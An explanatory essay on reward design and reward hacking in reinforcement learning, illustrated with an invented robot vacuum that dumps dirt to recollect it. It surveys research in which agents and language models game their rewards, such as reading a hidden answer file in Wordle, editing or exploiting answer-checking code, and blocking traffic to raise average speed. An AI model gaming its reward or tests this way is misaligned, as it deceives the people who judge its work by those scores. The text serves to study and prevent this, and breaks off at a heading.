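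Doubling the penalty weight for danger to people barely changed the share of runs with a human collision, which went from 12.88% to 12.80%. Doubling the weight for falling behind left the average following distance at 2.26 metres and raised human collisions to 15.44%. The limits gave more control over the robot's behaviour. Moving from the setting that favoured closeness to the one that favoured safety cut human collisions from 14.24% to 8.80%, but increased the share of runs in which the robot lost the person from 3.20% to 10.08%. The best version with limits completed 78.08% of its runs, compared with 71.60% for the best version with penalties. On a real robot, the policy completed 7 of 10 test runs.

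The comparison is slightly biased toward the limits, because Gong and colleagues changed two limits at once but only one weight at a time. Their constrained version also kept a fixed collision term in its reward, so it supplements a penalty rather than fully replacing it.

Tayal and Nambi report a larger gain over training with no safety mechanism. On a simulated indoor navigation task, a robot trained without one reached its goal with no safety violation in 45% of runs, at an average safety cost of 13.2. With a Lagrange multiplier, that share rose to 59% and the average safety cost fell to 1.82. On a harder task that also involved fetching an object, the safety cost fell only from 14.1 to 8.98.

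### What the designer still has to choose

With the multiplier, the designer no longer has to choose $P$, but she must choose $d$. A limit of zero rules out every policy with any risk, so a clumsy robot again stays in its dock. A limit of 0.01 allows three or four bumps a year if the robot runs daily. The robot also has no reason to do better than the limit. In the example, it goes into the cat's corner one time in ten only because the limit allows it.

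The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it while hitting the cat once per run in one home out of 100, as long as it is harmless in the other 99. At best, the policy meets the limit by the end of training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that the multiplier method often breaks its limit during training, which makes it a poor choice when safety matters at that stage. The invented robot bumped the cat at ten times the permitted rate for its first five rounds. Its designer should train it in simulation, or with a stuffed toy in place of the cat.

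The multiplier stops adjusting once training ends. Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting around robots that had finished training, and the multiplier method's average safety cost on one navigation task rose from 14.6 to 22.7. A vacuum that leaves the factory before the cat starts to shed has a similar problem, because its policy reflects a penalty of about 40 and the penalty needs to be 200 once there is fur.

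Tayal and Nambi prefer not to use a penalty in most situations. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. If it can, they train it only on the task, and if it can't, they train it only to get back to safety. On a simulated wheeled robot, the success rate was 54% with this method and 33% when they used the same danger estimates as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier.

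### What counts as a hit?

Penalties and limits both require a way to count hits on the cat. The simplest is a switch behind the bumper, but it can't distinguish a cat from a chair leg, and it may not trigger when the brush runs over a tail lying flat on the floor.

Even in a laboratory, the designer has to decide what counts as a collision. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, trained a robot arm under constraints and ran it on real hardware. The arm incurs a cost of 1 whenever its body touches something. Its gripper may touch things while picking them up, but at other times the arm incurs a cost if a corner of the box drawn around the gripper comes within 2.5 centimetres of an obstacle. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) counts active and passive collisions with people separately and records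 how much of the time the robot stays more than half a metre away from them. A vacuum designer might similarly want to distinguish a robot that drives into the cat from a cat that walks into the robot.

The closest real counterpart to the vacuum and the cat is probably the robotic lawn mower and the hedgehog. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* describes collision tests of 19 mower models on hedgehog carcasses, with damage graded from 0 for no contact to 4 for injury. Some mowers caused injury, while others pushed the animal, detected it and turned away. Only one test ended with no contact, and when the researchers repeated it they got a 3. A yes-or-no count of contacts would have scored a gentle nudge and a serious wound the same. The carcasses couldn't run away, though, as a live hedgehog might. An earlier study of 18 mowers, *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden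 Level*, acknowledges that its tests cannot show how often mowers and hedgehogs meet or how a live hedgehog would react, and the expected number of hits depends on both.

A robot can also harm a cat without touching it, by frightening it. In *Behavioural adaptation of 158 rescued dogs from abroad*, roughly half of the dogs feared particular household objects, according to their owners, and vacuum cleaners were among the main ones. Most calmed down within minutes, though some did so only after somebody removed the object or switched it off. That study covered dogs, but cats can be frightened too, and their fear is hard to measure. A robot that watched only for cats running away could miss some frightened ones, because a stressed cat may fight, flee or freeze, as *The Influence of Noise Level on the Stress Response of Hospitalized Cats* explains. On camera, a cat frozen with fear may look much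 like a sleeping cat.

| What the designer counts | What it picks up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the bumper | Driving into the cat's body | A tail under the brush, a frightened cat |
| Coming within half a metre | Close approaches, including harmless ones | Fright at the noise from across the room |
| The cat running away | Some frightened cats | Cats that freeze |
| Complaints from the owner | Injuries and distress that she notices | Whatever happens while she is out |

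Graded measures of danger help with some of this, because they give the robot a signal before contact. Tayal and Nambi compared a plain collision signal with a score from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. On the wheeled robot, the graded score raised success from 31% to 54%, but the average safety cost also rose, from 2.80 to 6.90. The score is a weighted sum, with 5 points for being close to an obstacle, 4 for heading towards one, 5 for touching one, 2 for a blocked view and 3 for a lack of room to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi chose those weights by hand, and a designer who adopts a similar score for the cat will have more weights to set than before.

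None of the measures in the table covers a cat shut in a room. Suppose the robot nudges a door closed while the cat is on the other side. It can then clean the whole floor without bumping the cat, coming near it or seeing it run away. The robot gets a perfect score on the bumper count, but the cat can't reach its food, water or litter tray until somebody comes home.

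## Why does each patch tend to open another loophole?

Suppose the designer keeps the original reward of +1 per unit collected and adds a penalty of 45 for each bump. Cleaning around the cat carries a 10% risk of a bump, so the robot now does better to stay out of that corner. If it cleans honestly, it collects the 6 units elsewhere and earns 6 instead of 10. A robot that dumps dirt and collects it again loses much less. It can empty its bin eight times in the safe part of the room and spend the other 52 minutes collecting, for a return of 52. Before the penalty it earned 55. (The robot's figures are again invented, with $\gamma = 1$.)

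Dumping used to earn five and a half times as much as cleaning without dumping, and now it earns almost nine times as much. Once the robot has collected the 6 safe units, it can earn more only by risking 45 points to gain 4, or by emptying its bin, which takes one minute.

Dumping also makes the penalty look more effective than it is. A run without dumping gains 4 points from the cat's corner, so the break-even penalty is 40. A run with dumping gains only 3, the difference between 55 and 52, so any penalty above 30 keeps the robot out. A designer who checks only the number of bumps will see the robot staying well away from the cat, and may conclude that her reward function is nearly finished.

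A penalty can also give the robot a reason to do something that was pointless before. The better rule rewards the fall in floor dirt, so the robot earns nothing by dumping dirt. With the bump penalty added, the robot earns 6 if it stays out of the corner. But it could earn 10 by running its motor at full power a metre from the cat until the cat leaves, then cleaning the corner. Without the penalty, frightening the cat would only waste a minute, because the robot could earn the same 10 by cleaning around it.

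### Four patches and a bald rug

The table starts again from a reward of +1 per unit collected. The designer adds a patch each time she sees a problem, and keeps the earlier patches in place. Cleaning without tricks earns 6 throughout. Each return is for one trick used alone, but a robot that combined several could earn more.

| Patch (all figures invented) | Cheapest behaviour that still pays | Return | What the designer notices |
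|---|---|---|---|
| −45 per bump | Dumps dirt away from the cat and collects it again | 52 | Dirt on the floor after an hour of cleaning |
| −1 per unit leaving the bin, except at the dock | Empties its bin into the dock's open tray and takes the dirt back out | 52 | A clean floor outside the cat's corner, and a robot that never stops |
| No reward for dirt picked up at the dock | Tips over the plant pot and collects the soil | 26 | An empty plant pot |
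| −25 for tipping over the pot | Works fluff loose from the rug, at three minutes per unit | 24 | A bald patch on the rug, some weeks later |

Every patch does what she wrote it to do, and the return from cheating falls by more than half. But the damage becomes harder to see. She finds dirt on the floor the same evening, while a rug can wear for weeks before anybody looks at it closely. A patch can also lead to the next loophole. The robot has to empty its bin somewhere, so she exempted the dock from the penalty, and the robot moved its dumping there.

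The reward for picking things up caused all four behaviours. Rewarding the vacuum for reducing the dirt on the floor would have removed that cause with a single change. Instead, the designer patched the behaviours she could see, and each patch left the cause in place.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found something similar when they automated the cycle of exploit and patch. They trained language models inside 72 simulated systems of rules and turned each successful exploit into a new written rule that later attempts had to obey. They ran five of the systems for 100 rounds. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes was still growing at the end. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism alone, so later strategies did much the same thing while appearing to comply. Penalties up to 20 times larger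 delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the models eventually found. A language model simulated the consequences and judged which loopholes counted, so the study is better evidence that the pattern exists than of its strength in real institutions.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave this pattern its usual name in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment. If an agent's best option is $X$ and the designer adds a penalty meant to cover everything like $X$, the agent's next-best option may be the most similar one the penalty misses.

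The article's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It tells jokes and helps with the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it plans to invent a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anybody, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more patch, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish, and all seems well until it becomes more capable again.

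Arbital gives three conditions for expecting each patch to open another loophole. The agent must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever made the forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. The possibilities must be too varied for the designer to be sure she has described all the similar options. And she must be unable to write down exactly what she values. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works just like it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because a programmer can define checkmate exactly and doesn't need to keep patching her definition of winning. The vacuum meets all three. Its training favours whatever raises the dirt count, a living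 room offers many ways to do that, and nobody has an exact definition of a home in good order.

People also find new loopholes when old ones are closed. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses that expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of the law often switch to a similar practice that it doesn't cover. According to Arbital, people obeying laws are a poor analogy for an algorithm, but the example still shows that the problem doesn't require an unusual kind of mind.

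In a comment below the article, a reader called Paul agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it describes a real danger. He thinks a design like "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looks so hopeless that sensible people won't build it. He may be right about a system meant to make humanity happy, but a vacuum whose reward function consists of +1 for dirt and a list of penalties fits that description.

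Part of the difficulty is that a reward function puts a value on everything, including whatever the designer leaves out. Amodei and colleagues explain that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may give no weight to the others, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain. In the reward function above, the rug has a weight of zero. A designer who had never thought about the rug would have no view on how much fluff was worth a unit of dirt, but training uses the zero anyway. She can add a penalty for the rug once she thinks of it. Amodei and colleagues make this point about a robot that might break a vase, then ask what happens when there are many kinds of "vase", such as electrical sockets and walls.

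### When can a proxy never mislead?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could avoid all this by choosing a proxy that is incomplete but always points the right way. In symbols, with $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, the pair is hackable for a given environment and set of policies if two policies in the set satisfy

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

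Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the true one.

In the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean, leaving the kitchen out of the proxy reward did no harm when the attic, bedroom and kitchen were each truly worth 1. Rounding can also be harmless. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the proxy never reverses the true order, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. But if the kitchen is truly worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

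These examples assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, even the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. In a made-up example, suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom in 40% of runs, while another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom in 50% of runs. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the expected proxy return from 0.4 to 0.5 but lowers the expected true return from 1.4 to 0.5.

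Skalse and colleagues proved that a similar problem arises in every environment of the kind they studied, with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions by chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that leaves out something the designer cares about usually meets neither condition.

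The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, the expected number of times policy $\pi$ takes $a$ in $s$, with later times discounted. Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward function is then like a tilted board, with the same uphill direction everywhere. A policy that has some chance of taking every action can change slightly in any direction the environment allows. For any two reward functions, some small step therefore goes up on one board and down on the other, unless both boards tilt the same way or one of them is flat.

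Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if training discards policies with a poor score. It applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, however small, and to policies that are nearly but not fully deterministic.

That result no longer holds when the set of policies is finite. For any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, and for any true reward, some other reward function is unhackable without being equivalent or flat. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it reverses, and when the first pair ties, the changed reward no longer distinguishes those two policies but still ranks no pair in the wrong order. This guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the designer's own proxy is safe. The original reward for dirt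 fails even on a set of two runs, the one that hits the cat and the cautious one.

### What happens to whatever the designer leaves out

Hackability concerns how policies are ranked, and doesn't measure how much harm a bad trade does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when that harm has no limit. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources keep her from having unlimited amounts of everything. She gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as much as it can.

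If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by trading a little of it for more of something in the proxy, so it would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot has already cleaned the rug reasonably well and can make it cleaner by brushing harder. The first extra point of cleanliness causes 1 unit of wear, and each further point causes twice as much as the last. The designer would accept up to 3 units of wear per point. After one, two, three, four and five extra points, her total net gain is 2, 3, 2, −3 and −16. A proxy that measures only cleanliness keeps rising with every point. If the brush is too soft to cause more than 3 units of wear in total, the robot has to stop after two points, which happens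 to be where her net gain is highest.

The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* covers the version without the soft brush. For any level of value, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, provided that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises to the end and that nobody changes the proxy on the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, optimising it eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

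Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from weaker assumptions. They adapt a well-known result from the economics of employment, that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer measures. In their model, an agent with limited effort, whose behaviour depends at least partly on its score, puts too little effort into whatever the score omits. For the vacuum, the limit is its sixty minutes. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium and compare attempts to fix it to whack-a-mole. But they prove only that the result falls short of the best possible one, which most owners would accept from a vacuum.

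Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a good formal argument for patching. Suppose the person updates the proxy at regular intervals and always includes the attributes she currently cares about most. Suppose also that the robot changes the world slowly compared with her updates, and sacrifices other attributes only when this helps the proxy. The robot's work between updates then leaves her better off, until the attributes she would add matter as much to her as the ones already in the proxy. If the robot can instead hold everything outside the proxy constant, all its gains are real. General penalties for side effects are based on this idea. With regular updates, a designer who inspects the rug every evening could add it to the reward function while she is still 3 ahead, but one who notices a bald patch after some weeks may already be at −16.

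### When patching comes to an end

None of these theorems shows that a particular robot will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable if some elaborate behaviour scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, even if an agent is unlikely to learn that behaviour. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to the harmful policies.

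Some repairs work. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a designer's flawed reward function and add a learned correction. Their program trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as an older or simpler controller. From judgements about which run is better, it learns mainly to lower rewards that were too high. It matched or beat the alternatives on all four tasks they tested, including the tomato-watering grid in which an agent could make dry plants look watered. A simulation supplied the judgements using the true reward, which the vacuum's designer doesn't have.

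Their guarantee relies on the exception for finite sets. Under fairly strong assumptions, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. This rules out a robot that scores higher than the old controller while doing a worse job, but the guarantee doesn't cover any other policy. On a task of giving insulin to patients with diabetes, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

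Designers of tests for AI agents have had some success with repeated patching. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that three rounds of patching largely secured tests with strong isolation, deterministic scoring and structured outputs, while other tests remained highly vulnerable after a first patch.

A designer can also stop before she has closed every loophole. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on open-ended medical tasks, using rewards based on written lists of criteria. Before training on a task, one model wrote two answers, an honest one and one that met the criteria while being as useless as possible. If the honest answer did not win by a clear margin, the program repaired the list and tested it again. Nearly 99% of the original lists failed this test. Dai and colleagues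 allowed at most two repairs, then used the list even if the useless answer still won. Adding this step raised the smaller of their two models' score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points, so patching helped even when it was incomplete.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many loopholes there are and whether anybody can find them in time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that "No single bad outcome is inevitable", since a designer can typically patch any failure once she has identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. They also prove a lower bound on how much information a safe reward function must contain. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must describe before one turns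 out to be achievable.

The basic version of that theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help in judging another. This seems too pessimistic for a home, where the penalty for breaking one vase is a good guide to the penalty for breaking the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Both versions concern an agent capable enough to find the best policy for its proxy. In their model, an agent that acts at random does little harm.

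A home is very different from noughts and crosses, and even a crude model of the vacuum's room has too many policies to check. Suppose the room has ten areas of floor, each clean or dirty, and the robot can be on any of them or at the dock, with three actions to choose from. That gives 11,264 states, and the number of policies that assign one action to each state has more than 5,000 digits. The model leaves out the plant pot, the rug and the cat, which moves by itself and may learn to avoid or attack the robot. Wang and Huang assume that the number of things an evaluator has to check grows with the number of pairs of tools an agent can combine, and the same seems plausible for a vacuum that can suck, brush, push doors and make noise.

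A home also changes after the designer has finished. Fur builds up, somebody buys a new rug, and in December there may be a tree that drops needles when the robot bumps into it. At +1 per unit collected, the robot can earn reward by bumping the tree and collecting the needles, much as it could with the plant pot, and none of the patches in the table mentions a tree.

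## Would a trained robot actually find the loophole?

A loophole does harm only if the robot learns to use it. Under the original rule of +1 per unit collected, the best policy is to keep dumping the bin and collecting the dirt again for the whole hour, for a return of 55. But training works by letting the robot act and making the actions that led to reward more likely. If the robot never empties its bin onto the floor during training, it never receives the extra reward, so it learns to clean once and wait, for a return of 10.

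### Finding it by accident

The random actions a robot takes in training can lead it to a loophole. Suppose the invented robot has learned to clean the floor in ten minutes and then wait. In 4% of the spare minutes, the training program makes it choose at random among driving, sucking, brushing and emptying the bin. It then has a 1% chance of emptying the bin in any spare minute, so over fifty spare minutes it empties the bin at least once in about 40% of runs. Since it already collects any dirt it comes across, emptying the bin usually earns it up to 10 extra points. The robot would probably find this loophole quickly in training.

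Wearing out the rug takes more luck. Suppose the robot gets a unit of fluff only after brushing the same spot for three minutes in a row. At 1% per minute, this happens in about one run in 21,000. A robot that practises once a day in a real living room would need 57 years on average to do it once, while a simulator doing a thousand runs an hour would need less than a day.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this kind of reasoning on language models learning to solve maths problems. A second language model judged the answers, and some judges accepted worthless ones, such as a lone curly bracket. For each trick of this kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure before training:

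$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of answers that use the trick, and $a$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the trick earns a reward. A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The trick that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6.

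The models hardly ever produced these tricks unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on examples. One model that had not seen the examples produced a trick 5 times in 76,800 answers and learned none. In the main runs, the models learned no trick with an exposure below about 1.9. With 256 runs per training step, the invented robot's exposure would be about 100 for dumping and about 0.01 for the rug. The threshold for a robot could be very different, but the two exposures are so far apart that the robot would very likely learn dumping first.

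A trained system can find a loophole sooner if it gets more attempts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of language models on programming problems in *SimHack*. Giving a model more attempts at each problem could make hacking take over earlier. But some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the point where half of their attempts were hacks.

### Is reward the robot's goal?

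Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and so shapes the agent's habits. He objects to the common assumption that a trained agent is trying to get reward. A robot that gets a point for each unit of dirt learns to notice dirt, drive to it and suck it up, but this doesn't automatically give it the goal of getting more points. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach an optimal policy, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and a robot that did this in a real house would soon fall down the stairs.

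Turner doubts that training will normally produce an agent that cares about the reward signal itself, such as a robot that tampers with its dirt counter. But he accepts that trained systems often find unintended ways to score well. His objection doesn't rule out dumping, because a robot can dump its bin for the whole hour out of habit, without any idea of what reward is.

Others think the objection covers fewer agents than Turner suggests. An online forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports a reply from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Planning algorithms are the clearest example. Suppose the robot has a model of the room in which emptying the bin puts dirt on the floor and collecting dirt earns a point. If it searches that model for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, it can discover the dumping loophole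 without ever having spilled anything.

Turner's argument was mainly about algorithms that adjust a policy directly from experience, so he and gwern disagree less than they seem to. He has also withdrawn one part of the argument for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. For the vacuum, the practical question is how much its training relies on habit versus search.

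### A pit worth falling into

You can't tell just by watching a trained agent misbehave whether the reward function or the training is at fault. Jueng (2026) demonstrates this in *Q-Learning Lab* with a classroom program. An agent starts in one corner of a grid of 25 squares, and its goal is the opposite corner. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, entering either of two pits normally loses 10, and any other step loses 0.1. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or a pit.

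Students can change the reward for falling into a pit. At +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten repetitions of the experiment. This looks like reward hacking, but the arithmetic says otherwise. The nearest pit is four steps away and the goal is eight. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a pit reward of $R$, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{pit}} = 0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

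$$G_{\text{goal}} = 0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38$$

At $R = 5$ the pit returns about 4.0, so the best policy still goes to the goal. The agent doesn't learn that policy because the pit is closer and ends the run, which leaves it little chance to discover the goal. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits first mistaking it for reward hacking.

The two returns are equal at $R = 7.774$. At +20 the pit returns 16.86, and the agent again ended up there in all ten repetitions. This time it had found the best policy, so the problem was the reward function. More training could help at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent better at reaching the pit.

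An exploration failure can also hide a bad reward function. If the vacuum earns +1 per unit of dirt and learns to clean once and wait, its designer sees a clean floor and a quiet robot and concludes that her reward function works. Then she moves training to a faster simulator, or raises the share of random actions to help the robot with corners, and the extra exploration leads it to start dumping dirt.

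She could check for this as Jueng did, by computing the best policy and comparing it with the learned one. Jueng used value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the best return available from each state. It doesn't have to list every policy, so a computer can easily handle a crude model of a room with about 11,000 states. But this check finds only loopholes that exist in the model. If the designer leaves out the plant pot, the best policy in the model won't tip it over.

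### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. It divides reward hacking into cases where the reward function is flawed and cases where the environment is flawed. In the second kind, the reward function is reasonable, but the simulator or physical setting lets the agent bypass the task.

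Researchers training teams of agents to fight in the strategy game StarCraft II ran into both a flawed reward and a flawed environment. They rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, and the agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again. This is almost the same mistake as rewarding a vacuum for collecting dirt it has spilled. In other experiments, the agents left the area where the researchers' program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought rather well. The researchers fixed this flaw in the environment by changing what happened at the boundary.

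Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. The vacuum's dumping is just as hard to classify, because the designer can fix it either by rewarding the reduction in dirt on the floor or by keeping the old reward and fitting a bin that opens only at the dock.

A detail of the training setup can keep an agent from discovering a trick. In a standard walking task for a simulated humanoid robot, the run ends as soon as the robot's body drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff and searched for as many ways of moving as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not move with zero foot contact. It fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with both feet almost entirely off the ground. With the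 cutoff in place, the run would have ended before the robot could learn this. Likewise, if the vacuum's run ended when it returned to its dock, it would have no spare minutes to discover dumping.

Real hardware can have loopholes that no simulator contains. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to build an oscillator on a physical circuit board. They wanted a steady signal at 25 kilohertz and deliberately left out the capacitors that usually set the timing. One circuit got a near-perfect score without oscillating stably. The board's tracks acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled only two milliseconds at a time, and the signal looked steady enough over that period.

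A loophole can also go unnoticed until an agent explores widely enough to find it. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers set agents the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent trained partly on rewards derived from a language model succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far better than expected. It had stayed on the first level, eaten a yellow mold and started to hallucinate, which made monsters change their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The task's program counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found the trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more widely.

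Collections like this one show what can happen, but not how often. Researchers remember and submit the runs that surprised them and leave out the ones that went as expected. Without a count of the uneventful runs, we can't tell from 26 cases whether reward hacking happens in most training runs or in one in a thousand. Dharna and colleagues write that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. This testimony is useful, but many of those loopholes may, like the rug, be ones that an ordinary training run would never find.

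### Do more capable agents find more loopholes?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and tracked the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks earned less true reward.

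| Flaw in the proxy | Example from traffic | Similar flaw for the vacuum (invented) | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for bumping the cat | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commuting time | Dirt collected instead of a clean floor | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | A camera that sees only one room | 1 of 1 |

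In four of the five cases, the fall was sudden. One traffic agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, with average speed as its proxy. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the agents stopped their cars on the slip road permanently. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average journey took longer because the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived. This change would have been hard to predict from the results with smaller networks.

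Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on flying smoothly. The true reward rose at first, then fell as training went on. In most of the nine cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer who compared them on early runs would have seen little sign of a problem.

The count of five depends partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk. Agents with larger networks did reduce that risk, so many patients would prefer them. They did worse only because the true reward was the total cost of treatment, and they used more insulin.

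Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as agents grew more capable, unless somebody found countermeasures. Results from 2025 and 2026, nearly all on language models, are more mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents do on tests they can see and on tests they can't. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but every model had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, but could not rule out that the hacking was moving to harder tasks.

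Some evidence supports that suspicion. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and made the games harder in steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more as the games got harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

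These results are consistent with those of Pan and colleagues if we consider how much reward an agent can earn honestly. A good enough coding model can pass every test honestly, so it gains nothing by cheating. The traffic agent could not honestly match the average speed it got by blocking the slip road. Likewise, a vacuum rewarded per unit of dirt collected will always earn less by cleaning honestly than by dumping dirt and collecting it again, however skilled it is. If it is instead rewarded for reducing the dirt on the floor, a more capable robot gains nothing by dumping.

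A model's earlier training also matters. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained by reinforcement learning directly from that base cheated in 13.9% of runs and the other in 0.6%, although their later training also differed in other ways. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and access to the code that checked the answers. When they trained eight models directly on this task, only two learned to cheat. They then took the models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and trained them on the task again. This time, all but one of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to cheat.

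A loophole is also much easier to reuse than to find. Roth and colleagues had five models play a series of Wordle games with the answer hidden in a file. The models often needed several games to find the file, and two never did. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again.

Lyu and colleagues found that difficulty also matters during training. The model came to rely on tricks only for problems it rarely solved. On those problems, a trick was often the only answer in a batch to earn a reward, so it had a large effect on what the model learned. The vacuum's fifty spare minutes are an extreme case, because the vacuum can then earn nothing without a trick.

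## How often do experts get reward functions wrong, and what checks catch the errors?

The vacuum's designer could train the robot, watch what it does, and change the reward function if she dislikes the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way, by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people use this method.

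### Thirty experts and a small grid

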